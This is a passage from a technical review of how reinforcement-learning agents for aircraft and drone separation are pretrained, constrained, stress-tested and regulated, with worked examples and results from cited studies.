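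Under the random policy, 14.8 aircraft per episode lost separation, averaged over the three sectors. This rate can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on violations in the second stage. The last 150 of the 908 episodes were perfect, and at the random rate the other 758 would have produced about 11,000 aircraft with a loss of separation. The true number must be far lower, because the policy was good from the start. By comparison, training from scratch on the mixture would have produced about 275,000 such aircraft if the loss rate fell linearly to zero.

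On the same straight-line assumption, though, pretraining in sector C would have produced about 430,000 violations. For a single new environment, then, transfer moved most of the violations to the earlier sector and may have increased the total. It would reduce the total if enough environments reused the same policy. If each saved 36,264 episodes, as the mixture did, two would offset the pretraining.

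The exploration settings also have to suit a pretrained network. PPO samples from the network's own probabilities, so it uses the earlier training from the first step. A DQN restarted with an exploration rate of 1 would act at random instead of using its pretrained values.

Pretraining can also take place in a simpler simulator. Moec, Groot and Ellerbroek (2025), in *Mixed-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Conflict-Resolution*, trained five algorithms for 3 million steps each, first in a simpler simulator and then in a detailed one. SAC did best with 60 per cent of its steps in the simpler simulator, where its final reward was 24 per cent higher and its training time 20 per cent lower than with detailed simulation alone. With 40 per cent of its steps in the simpler simulator, DDPG's reward rose by 37 per cent and its training time fell by 16 per cent. PPO and A2C, the two on-policy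 methods, gained almost nothing or got worse.

This does not necessarily contradict the result for D2MAV-A, which also uses PPO. Moec and colleagues counted pretraining as part of the training budget, and by that measure D2MAV-A would have gained nothing either. They reported reward and time, so their results show that some algorithms learned faster, but not that losses of separation fell. Pretraining moves part of the trial and error, and its violations, to the simulator that needs less computation.

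### Letting an agent adjust a geometric rule

Modified Voltage Potential (MVP) is a conflict-resolution rule that works as if aircraft repelled each other like electric charges. Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2022), in *Improving Algorithm Conflict Resolution Manoeuvres with Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works. The rule first predicts where both aircraft will be at their closest approach, at time $t^*$. Let $d$ be the vector from the other aircraft to this one at that moment and $R$ the minimum separation. If $d$ is shorter than $R$, the rule pushes the predicted position outwards until it is a distance $R$ away. Dividing this displacement by the time left gives the change in velocity:

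$$\Delta v = \frac{R - \lVert d \rVert}{t^*}\,\frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

Suppose two drones would pass 20 metres apart in 60 seconds and the minimum separation is 50 metres. The rule has to move the predicted position by 30 metres, so it changes the drone's velocity by 0.5 metres per second. With 10 seconds left, the change would be 3 metres per second. If both drones follow the rule, they move in opposite directions and pass about 80 metres apart.

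When a drone has several conflicts at once, the rule adds up the corrections, which can cancel out. For example, the drone would hold its course if one neighbour were predicted to pass close on its left and another equally close on its right. The neighbours can still move away, unless other traffic pushes them back.

Ribeiro and colleagues used a SAC agent to choose the settings of the MVP rule for each conflict instead of steering the drones itself. The agent set the look-ahead time, from 0 to 600 seconds, and decided whether the rule could change heading, speed or both. In a second version, it also decided on altitude. They compared the agent with MVP using a fixed look-ahead of 300 seconds and every available type of change. They had found 300 seconds to be the best fixed value for the training traffic.

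About 576 drones at a time flew at one altitude over 144 square nautical miles, with separation minimums of 50 metres horizontally and 50 feet vertically. The agent trained for 150 episodes of 20 minutes each and converged after about 90 episodes. In nine new traffic scenarios, the combined method had fewer losses of separation than plain MVP at all three densities, including one 50 per cent above the training density. The remaining losses were slightly more severe, and the extra manoeuvres caused more secondary conflicts and longer flights.

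When the agent could change only heading and speed, it changed both in 99.7 per cent of cases, with an average look-ahead of 426 seconds. When it could also change altitude, it changed all three in about half the cases, with an average look-ahead of 137 seconds. In most of the others it changed heading and speed, looking 512 seconds ahead. A climb or descent can start later because it quickly takes a drone out of the single traffic layer. Plain MVP did not improve when given the agent's average look-ahead, so the benefit came from adapting the settings to each conflict.

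This design makes exploration less dangerous because, in a conflict between two drones, no setting makes the rule steer one towards the other. But the agent can effectively switch the rule off, either by setting the look-ahead to zero or by disallowing both heading and speed changes. If an untrained agent made each yes-or-no choice at random, it would disallow both a quarter of the time. Allowing only speed changes would not help two drones flying straight at each other, because the correction has to be sideways.

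The worst random settings are about as bad as having no conflict resolution. Without it, each training scenario had about 600 losses of separation, which would total about 54,000 over the 90 episodes before convergence. Ribeiro and colleagues plot losses per episode but don't give the actual total, which was presumably lower because many random settings leave the rule working. A designer could make training safer by setting a minimum look-ahead and always allowing heading changes.

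The combined method does not guarantee separation. Ribeiro and colleagues note that MVP ensures opposite manoeuvres only when two aircraft are in conflict, so in larger conflicts several aircraft may still move in the same direction. The agent also can't learn manoeuvres that MVP would not produce. Ribeiro and colleagues accept this limit because they found that learned policies could not match geometric methods in dense traffic. Agents that Groot and colleagues later trained at very high density did better than a geometric rule, although on the narrower task of changing layers.

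In *Using Reinforcement Learning in a Layered Airspace to Improve Layer Change Decision* (2022), the same three researchers left MVP switched on for every drone. Their agents controlled only layer changes, including which altitude layer to enter and how to merge into it. If an agent chose a crowded layer, MVP could still try to resolve the resulting conflict. The trained agents produced fewer conflicts and losses of separation than hand-written rules for changing layers. Keeping MVP on should also reduce violations during training, because exploration cannot disable it.

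### Copying controllers' decisions

Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict an expert's action in each recorded situation, typically by minimising the squared difference between the predicted action and the expert's. Training on recordings causes no losses of separation, but the policy may cause some when it first controls aircraft.

Recordings of real traffic contain few conflicts to learn from. In *Identifying Potential Conflicts and Corresponding Resolutions in the Upper Airspace*, Renkhoff (2025) searched 13 weeks of Swedish traffic for instructions that had resolved a potential conflict. Among 167,547 flights, he found 135 heading instructions and 3,720 altitude instructions, about one for every 43 flights. He cites a French study that found 4,950 such situations in 78,316 flights. The higher rate is partly because the French airspace is busier, but some of the deviations counted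 may have had other causes.

Even these examples include few near-losses. Because his predictions were imprecise, Renkhoff counted a potential conflict whenever two aircraft were predicted to come within 10 nautical miles and 1,200 feet of each other. Typical minimums are 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet, so some of the aircraft would have stayed legally separated without intervention. He also kept only instructions that increased the distance between the aircraft. The data show how controllers prevent conflicts early, but not what to do once two aircraft are 4 nautical miles apart and closing.

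A cloned policy can easily reach such situations. Suppose it makes a mistake in 1 per cent of decisions when the traffic resembles its training data. Over 100 decisions, or 20 minutes at 12-second intervals, it would average one mistake if it always recovered at once. If every decision after the first mistake were also wrong, because the traffic no longer resembled the recordings, it would average 37.

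*An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control* (2024) describes this problem in networks trained to fly aerobatic manoeuvres. The cloned policies recovered poorly when the aircraft started slightly off course. The paper proposes a version of DAgger, a method in which the learner acts, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and these examples are added to the training data. For air traffic, this would mean letting the learner make mistakes in a simulator, or having a controller take over before separation is lost.

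A policy can also agree closely with an expert and still fail in flight. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of agile drone flight, a cloned policy chose the same manoeuvre as the expert in 98.0 per cent of 5,000 test frames, with a median velocity error of 0.02 metres per second. But it failed all 60 test missions, crashing in 51.7 per cent and running out of time in the rest.

The policy had mostly learned to repeat its previous command, which it received as an input. Replacing that command with one from another frame changed the policy's output by 0.85 metres per second, whereas replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by only 0.01. An expert's commands change little from moment to moment, so copying the last one is almost always correct in the recordings. When the previous command was removed from the inputs, the policy copied the drone's measured velocity instead. DAgger did not remove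 the shortcut either.

A policy learned from air traffic data can take a similar shortcut, because controllers leave most aircraft alone most of the time. A policy that never gave any of the instructions Renkhoff looked for would agree with the controllers on almost 98 per cent of the flights. Bastas and Vouros (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling of Air Traffic Controllers' Policy to Resolve Conflicts*, study how to learn controllers' decisions for aircraft in conflict. This avoids much of the imbalance, but only a test in moving traffic can show whether the resulting policy keeps aircraft apart.

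### Learning offline from recorded traffic

Offline reinforcement learning, like cloning, trains on a fixed set of recordings, so it causes no new violations during training. Its recordings also include rewards, so it can learn that some decisions were better than others, whereas cloning copies them all.

Ordinary DQN generally fails in this setting, as *Resilient UAV Trajectory Planning via Few-Shot Meta-Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, partly because it overrates actions that are missing from the data. An agent that learns online would try such an action and correct its estimate, but an offline agent cannot. Conservative Q-learning addresses this by adding a penalty to the usual training error:

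$$\alpha\Big(\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s, a_{\text{data}})\Big),$$

where $a_{\text{data}}$ is the recorded action and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. Reducing this penalty lowers the values of other actions, especially high ones, and raises the value of the recorded action.

For example, suppose a controller slowed an aircraft down, and the network assigns that action a value of −0.1. It assigns −0.2 to holding speed and 0.3 to speeding up, which never appears in the data. Ordinary DQN would choose to speed up because that action has the highest value. The penalty lowers the values of speeding up and holding speed and raises the value of slowing down, in the proportions 0.44, 0.27 and 0.71. With enough weight on the penalty, slowing down ends up with the highest value.

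This correction keeps the agent close to what controllers did, but it cannot supply missing experience. If no recorded aircraft lost separation, the penalty for a loss never appears in the data, so the agent has no direct evidence from the rewards that ignoring a conflict is worse than resolving it. Data from a random policy would contain this evidence, but only because aircraft lost separation while the data was being collected.

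Offline learning on historical traffic has so far been used mainly for tasks other than separation. Memarzadeh and Kalyanam at NASA used it in *Runway Configuration Assistance* to advise controllers on which runways to use and in which direction. No published study appears to measure how many losses of separation are prevented by pretraining an agent offline before it learns in traffic.

### What can go wrong when learning resumes

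Further trial and error may improve a cloned or offline policy beyond the recorded decisions, but it also brings back exploratory actions, however good the starting policy is.

Further training can also make the policy worse. A policy cloned from controllers has no value network, so PPO has to train one from scratch. Until that network is accurate, its errors can make PPO underrate good actions and choose them less often. An agent trained offline has value estimates, but those for untried actions are guesses. If its data include no losses of separation, it may have to cause some to learn the penalty, as an untrained agent does.

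To reduce these risks, a designer can train the value network first while the policy stays fixed, and then limit how far each update moves the policy. Neither measure prevents unsafe actions, so a shield or safety filter is still useful at this stage.

Other methods use expert examples alongside the agent's own experience. Razzaghi and colleagues list a study that applied deep Q-learning from demonstrations to aircraft collision avoidance. This algorithm trains on stored expert decisions before the agent acts and keeps them in memory afterwards, so they still influence its updates. *CDRTrainer* (2026), a demonstration program for two-dimensional conflicts, combines expert examples with human feedback. Expert examples can shorten the random phase, but they don't by themselves limit what the agent tries later.

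### Starting with light traffic

In Brittain and colleagues' experiments, a network starting from random weights converged in 37,172 episodes on a mixture of sectors, compared with 68,912 in sector C alone. They think the mixture may have acted as a curriculum, which starts with easy tasks and makes them harder as the agent improves. The network could learn simple lessons in the easier sectors before it mastered the hardest one. They also suggest that the variety kept the network from overfitting to one sector.

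Li and colleagues used a planned curriculum of 12 stages. It raised in equal steps both the number of other aircraft, from 3 to 36, and the loss-of-separation threshold, from 4.5 to 10 kilometres. The agent moved to the next stage once it succeeded in at least 90 of the last 100 episodes.

The early stages should produce far fewer violations. For an aircraft that ignores the traffic, the expected number of losses of separation is roughly proportional to the number of other aircraft times the threshold distance. That product is 27 times higher in the last stage than in the first. Lighter traffic accounts for a factor of 12 and the smaller threshold for the remaining 2.2, though the smaller threshold only changes what counts as a loss and doesn't move the aircraft further apart. The air-taxi study by Choi and colleagues also began with a small separation distance.

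Li and colleagues compared the final policies with and without the curriculum, in traffic with 48 other aircraft. Without the curriculum, the agent lost separation in 6.4 per cent of test episodes and had an NMAC in 2.9 per cent. With it, those rates fell to 2.8 and 1.2 per cent, and training took about 14 per cent fewer steps to converge. The test does not show how much of the benefit came from lighter traffic, because the agent without the curriculum also had the full threshold and penalties from the start.

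The study does not report how many violations occurred during training, so it shows faster learning and a safer final policy, but not safer training. The agent can be promoted while failing in up to 10 per cent of episodes, and each promotion puts it in denser traffic than it has met before. If it passed each of the first 11 stages in the minimum of 100 episodes, it would spend 8,900 of its 10,000 episodes in the densest traffic.

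Training only in light traffic would avoid more violations but would probably produce a worse policy. Groot and colleagues concluded from their experiments with traffic density that training traffic should perhaps always be more complex than the traffic expected in service, even if that makes it unrealistic.

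## Training in simulation and deploying a fixed policy

Developers usually deal with training-time violations by training the agent entirely in a simulator, where it can lose separation as often as learning requires. They then test the trained policy and freeze the network's weights before it handles real traffic. A fixed policy no longer explores or updates, so it avoids the violations caused by learning. It can still lose separation because it learned the wrong behavior or because real traffic differs from simulated traffic.

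Razzaghi and colleagues explain that training a separation agent on real aircraft would be too expensive because of the damage it could cause. They add that no simulator can reproduce reality perfectly.

### Two drone studies that add protection after training

In *SIGN*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a drone to fly through a building and find the place shown in a photograph. The drone had to avoid walls and furniture, not other aircraft. They did not penalize collisions in the reward because they expected safety constraints to hinder exploration in narrow rooms. Training ran for 300 million steps.

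During the same training, a second network learned from the simulated collisions to predict the probability of a collision, given a depth image and the proposed command. In flight, a program changes any command whose predicted collision probability exceeds 0.5. If the probability is still above 0.5 after five changes, the program stops the drone's forward motion and makes it turn on the spot.

The drone reached its goal without a collision in 87 of 90 simulated test flights around poles. A simple rule steered it towards the goal, so the flights tested the safety module but not the learned policy. The drone flew at only 0.25 metres per second and, unlike an aeroplane, could stop.

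According to *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a reason to add a shield when real flights begin is that a simulator leaves out effects such as air drag and brief radio interference. In the paper's simulated case study, drones that trained with the shield on reached the required reliability of message delivery by episode 2,000, sooner than drones that trained without it.

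### How ACAS X avoids trial and error

ACAS X, the successor to the collision avoidance system TCAS, takes its decisions from a table that a computer calculates in advance. Razzaghi and colleagues describe this as a numeric lookup optimised for a probabilistic model. The calculation uses dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. With $k$ steps left and an altitude difference of $h$, the lowest expected cost is

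$$J_k(h) = \min_a \Big[c(a) + \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h,a)\, J_{k-1}(h')\Big],$$

where $c(a)$ is the cost of manoeuvre $a$ and $P$ gives the probability of each new altitude difference.

A much simpler problem shows how this works. Suppose two aircraft fly towards each other and collide if they are at the same altitude at closest approach. A collision carries a penalty of 1. At each step, one aircraft can stay level with no penalty, or climb or descend 100 feet with a penalty of 0.01. The other aircraft has a 1/4 chance of climbing 100 feet and a 1/4 chance of descending 100 feet, and otherwise stays level. The table gives the expected penalty for each choice.

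| Steps left | Altitude difference | Stay level | Move away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 feet | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 100 feet | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 200 feet | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 feet | 0.135 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 100 feet | 0.07 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 200 feet | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

The computer first fills in the rows for one step, then uses their lowest costs to calculate the rows for two steps. The best choice is to move away at a difference of 0 or 100 feet and to stay level at 200 feet. The computer can find these choices without any aircraft coming close to another, even in simulation, because the model already contains the probability of every outcome.

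The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the risk models in ACAS X as "developed through machine learning". The label fits only loosely, because ACAS X starts with probabilities that an agent learning by trial and error would have to discover.

Dynamic programming works for ACAS X because a few numbers are enough to describe an encounter between two aircraft. As with a shield, the calculation becomes far too large for a busy sector, which is one reason researchers use reinforcement learning there. Dynamic programming also doesn't remove the gap between model and reality. If real aircraft changed altitude more often than the model assumed, the table would recommend some manoeuvres too late.

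### Differences between simulated and real traffic

Wind changes an aircraft's speed over the ground. Suppose two aircraft fly at 300 knots on routes that cross at a right angle. The second is 4.2 nautical miles farther from the crossing point than the first, just enough to keep them 3 miles apart. A tailwind that the simulator did not include adds 12 knots to the second aircraft's speed. After ten minutes it has gained 2 miles, and the two would pass about 1.5 miles apart. An agent that receives real positions every 12 seconds can correct this, but only if it has learned to respond when a gap shrinks for no apparent reason.

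Errors in the reported positions and speeds are harder to correct, because the agent has no accurate data to respond to. In Zongo and Wei's drone tests, near mid-air collisions increased about twelvefold when the data were false.

A simulated aircraft may start to manoeuvre as soon as the agent chooses an action, while a real instruction may have to go by radio to a pilot, who repeats it and then sets the controls. This delay matters more for some manoeuvres than for others. A 30-second delay, for example, hardly affects a 10-knot speed change, which would have shifted the aircraft's position by less than 0.1 miles in that time. But two aircraft closing at 600 knots come 5 miles nearer in 30 seconds, so a late turn could fail to keep them separated.

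Pilots may also refuse an instruction, miss it or be unable to follow it. D2MAV-A trains among copies of itself, so it can learn to rely on neighbours giving way as it would. If a crew acts differently, the agent faces a situation that may never have come up in training.

The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws new conditions for every episode. With $\xi$ as the wind, errors, delays and pilot behaviour in one episode, the agent maximises its average return over a chosen range of conditions:

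$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big].$$

In the urban air traffic study described earlier, training on ten or more scenarios made the drop in performance on new ones negligible, which supports varying the training conditions. The real conditions still have to fall within the range the designer chose. An agent that cannot tell whether an instruction will take 5 or 60 seconds may have to act early every time, which causes unnecessary manoeuvres. Because the objective averages over conditions, a policy can score well and still fail in a rare combination such as strong wind and a slow response.

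### A run-time module for unfamiliar sectors

Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021), in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, measured how a fixed policy performs in sectors it was not trained on. They trained D2MAV-A in one simple sector, A, and tested it without further learning in three more complex ones. Sector B came from the original D2MAV-A study, and C and D were new. They also built a module that works alongside the trained network without retraining.

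One part of the module perturbs the inputs. It scales the state to values between 0 and 1, makes five copies and adds random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction to each. If the speed scale ran from 156 to 346 knots, for example, the noise could change a speed by up to 19 knots. The network chooses an action for each copy, and the module selects the most common one.

The other part uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units in the network and is normally used only in training. Here it stays on during operation. The network processes the same state five times, and each unit has a 0.2 probability of being switched off each time. If three passes select slowing down and two select holding speed, the module slows the aircraft with a probability of 60 per cent. When both parts operate together, the module draws one action in this way for each of the five noisy copies and then takes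 a vote among the five actions.

The table gives the average number of aircraft that lost separation, out of 30 per run.

| Test sector | Policy alone | With noisy inputs | With dropout | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5.40 | 1.40 | 2.79 | 2.40 |
| C | 4.31 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| D | 6.52 | 4.60 | 3.80 | 4.95 |

Every version of the module reduced the losses, but combining noise and dropout never worked better than using the more effective of the two alone. In sectors C and D, the combination did worse than either one. Noise worked better than dropout in sector B, and dropout worked better in C and D, so a designer could not have known in advance which to use.

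A vote makes the network's most common choice more likely, whether or not that choice is safe. If the network picks a safe action for 70 per cent of noisy inputs, independently each time, the vote of five picks it at least 84 per cent of the time. But if the network picks the safe action for only 40 per cent of inputs and one unsafe action for the rest, the vote picks the safe one only 32 per cent of the time. The module can therefore correct isolated errors, but it cannot make up for what the policy never learned. This may be why sector D improved so little.

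Guo and colleagues also changed the traffic density. The policy had trained with aircraft arriving 3 to 6 minutes apart. When aircraft arrived 2.6 to 3 minutes apart in sector C, the policy lost 11.20 aircraft per run alone and 0.80 with the combined module. With intervals of 6 to 10 minutes, the module made little difference in sectors B and D.

Guo and colleagues report these figures as averages over 50 runs, but an average of whole aircraft over 50 runs must be a multiple of 0.02, so it cannot be a figure such as 27.21 aircraft without a loss. Even if the zero in sector C comes from 50 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as a loss in 6 per cent of runs.

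A policy trained in sector B had no losses of separation in the original study's test, while the policy from sector A lost 5.40 aircraft per run there, or 1.40 with the best version of the module. The two studies may have used different arrival patterns, but the gap suggests that the module reduces the need for further training without replacing it. The experiment ran entirely in BlueSky and tested new routes and densities, but not wind, delays or pilots who don't follow instructions.

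### Searching for failures before deployment

A good policy fails rarely, so random testing can miss its weaknesses. Mathematical verification cannot yet replace testing because, as Razzaghi and colleagues explain, current methods can validate only very simple properties of shallow networks. Adaptive stress testing instead trains a second program to make the policy fail.

In *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei tested a 2019 system by Brittain and Wei that controls aircraft speed. Thirty aircraft flew along two crossing routes. Most followed the policy under test, while a few were controlled by an opposing policy trained with PPO. The opposing policy had the same three speed choices but an inverted reward. It received 1 for coming within 3 nautical miles of another aircraft and a smaller amount for coming within 10.

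A second kind of search changes the conditions instead of the pilots. It looks for speed limits under which the policy fails most often. After each test, a statistical model predicts the number of failures $\mu(x)$ for every possible setting $x$, along with its uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. The next test uses the setting with the highest value of

$$\mu(x) + k\,\sigma(x).$$

With $k = 1$, the search would try a minimum speed with 0.9 predicted failures and an uncertainty of 0.5 before one with 1.2 predicted failures and an uncertainty of 0.1. It therefore tries settings with many predicted failures as well as settings with uncertain predictions.

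The table compares both kinds of search, and a combination of them, with random choices. The first five rows are averages over 200 runs, and the last three give the worst result each search found.

| Disturbance | Aircraft that lost separation, trained search | Aircraft that lost separation, random search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 uncooperative aircraft | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| 2 uncooperative aircraft | 3.89 | 2.12 |
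| 5 uncooperative aircraft | 5.30 | 5.20 |
| 1 uncooperative, 1 without communication | 2.90 | 2.31 |
| 5 uncooperative, 10 without communication | 13.12 | 9.27 |
| Changed minimum speed | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Changed minimum and maximum speeds | 5.40 | 2.60 |
| Changed minimum speed and uncooperative aircraft | 7.00 | 4.80 |

An uncooperative aircraft leaves the test once it has lost separation, so it can normally cause only one event, involving two aircraft. In the first row, 1.84 of the 2.02 aircraft were in such events. The trained uncooperative aircraft therefore lost separation with another aircraft in about 92 per cent of runs, compared with about 52 per cent for one that chose its speed at random. With five uncooperative aircraft, training gave almost no advantage.

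Silent aircraft, which have no communication, always hold their speed, so they roughly model a crew that ignores every instruction. In runs with one silent aircraft and one opponent, encounters between the silent aircraft and those under the tested policy accounted for about one failed aircraft per run. If each loss of separation involved two aircraft, the silent one lost separation in about half the runs, even though it was not hostile.

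The results for speed limits are the most relevant to a change of aircraft type. One combination of limits led to 5.40 failures per run, even though all 30 aircraft followed the policy and could communicate. The search could raise the minimum speed from 156 knots to as high as 280 and lower the maximum from 346 to as low as 300. Aircraft with a narrower speed range are less able to move apart by changing speed, so some of these failures may have been impossible to prevent that way.

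Stress testing shows that a failure is possible, but not how likely it is in service. Real pilots don't try to lose separation, so the 92 per cent figure doesn't measure everyday risk. A search that finds no failures also proves little, because a better search might find some. Stress testing is useful in practice because it produces examples that developers can study and add to training, where the resulting losses of separation again happen only in a simulator.

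### When learning can put real aircraft at risk

If an agent continues to explore in live traffic, any violations it causes while learning will involve real aircraft. An agent that makes decisions every 12 seconds makes 100 of them for a flight that takes 20 minutes to cross a sector. With an exploration rate of 1 per cent, it would issue an average of one random command per flight.

Live fine-tuning could also take weeks. The pretrained D2MAV-A network needed 908 episodes, or 27,240 flights, to adapt to a mixture of sectors. A real sector with 600 flights a day would take about 45 days to supply that many.

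Developers can avoid this by recording the new traffic, updating the simulator and retraining there. They could also run the agent in the background while controllers make the decisions, so that it causes no losses of separation, but it would not observe the results of its own choices. Either way, the old policy stays in service until a new version is ready, and the stress tests with changed speed limits show how badly it might perform in the meantime.

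Flight tests carry a different risk because the policy, though usually fixed by then, is exposed to real wind, delays and sensors for the first time. A test team can limit the danger by flying two aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically while the software treats them as if they were at the same altitude, so they remain separated if the policy makes a mistake. Such tests are expensive, and a small number of them cannot show that the rate of separation loss is low.

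### Regulation of systems that keep learning

The FAA distinguishes "learned AI", which stays under the designer's control after training, from "learning AI", which adapts in operation. Its roadmap calls for different safety methods for each, and the chapter on aircraft certification applies to learned AI. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that learning AI "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance" and so weaken the original safety case.

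According to the passages that Unmanned Airspace quotes, developers of learned AI have to consider all the operating conditions the system will meet over its lifetime. The FAA would deal with changes in those conditions after approval under its existing programme for continued operational safety. Developers can use data collected in service to improve the system offline, but they have to show that each new version is safe, which limits how often they can update it.

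The roadmap is a plan for developing safety methods and has no regulatory force. The FAA released Version I in August 2024 and intends to revise it periodically. The roadmap deals mainly with systems on aircraft, so it would apply more directly to an onboard separation agent than to one in a control centre. The FAA acknowledges that the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI.

Conventional methods pose a difficulty because they assume a designer can explain every part of a system. The thesis *Safe and Trustworthy Deep Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Separation Assurance*, which includes the run-time module and the stress tests, also converts the network into a small decision tree that can be used to explain each choice. These explanations could help a reviewer find errors, but they do not make the choices safe.

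*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, assessed run-time assurance among other techniques. It recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the industry's technical standards, have a joint committee on AI in aviation.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own roadmap. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, reports that EASA expected pilot assistance and teamwork between humans and AI this decade, and fully autonomous airliners around 2050. These dates are for levels of autonomy and don't indicate whether the AI will learn in service, since a fully autonomous airliner could still use a fixed policy.

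The FAA's large AI airspace programme of 2026 is designed for strategic deconfliction, not tactical separation. The agency's announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), said that Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART) would coordinate schedules and trajectories before departure. Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) puts the contract with Air Space Intelligence at $875 million over 12 years. Chemello's *Feds Begin Leaving The Skies To AI In DC* (2026) reports that a limited rollout had begun by September, with full use expected by 2028.

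The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* fact sheet states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated. AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* quotes the president of the controllers' union as saying in April, "Humans will separate airplanes." The fact sheet does not state whether SMART's underlying models continue to learn. SMART updates its forecasts throughout the day, but a fixed model can do that whenever it receives new data.

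### Whether safety during training matters

Safety during training is arguably a minor issue in simulation, because simulated losses of separation harm nobody and can improve the final policy. The results of Groot and colleagues on dense training traffic, and of Hamilton and colleagues on training without a filter, support this view. A developer who plans to deploy a fixed policy could therefore put less effort into making exploration safe and more into testing the trained policy.

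The opposing argument is that simulation only postpones the risk until the policy meets conditions it did not train for. The policy from sector A had converged, yet it lost 5.40 of 30 aircraft per run in sector B in the same simulator. A fixed policy also cannot learn from a loss of separation in service, so it may repeat the mistake whenever the same situation arises, on any aircraft that uses it, until developers replace it.

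This is strong evidence against trusting a converged policy in new conditions, but it does not show that fewer violations in the simulator would have helped. A shield that prevented every loss of separation in sector A would not have given the agent any experience of sector B. If the shield used the same incorrect model of wind or aircraft performance as the simulator, it could fail in the same real situations as the policy. Broader training conditions, stress tests and protection in service address poor performance in new conditions more directly than reducing violations in the simulator does.

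Safety during training matters if an agent will learn on real aircraft, because a violation there endangers people. Even in a simulator, training with a safety filter on can be worthwhile if the filter will stay on in service, because a policy may work badly with a filter it has not trained with, as happened in the FAITH study.
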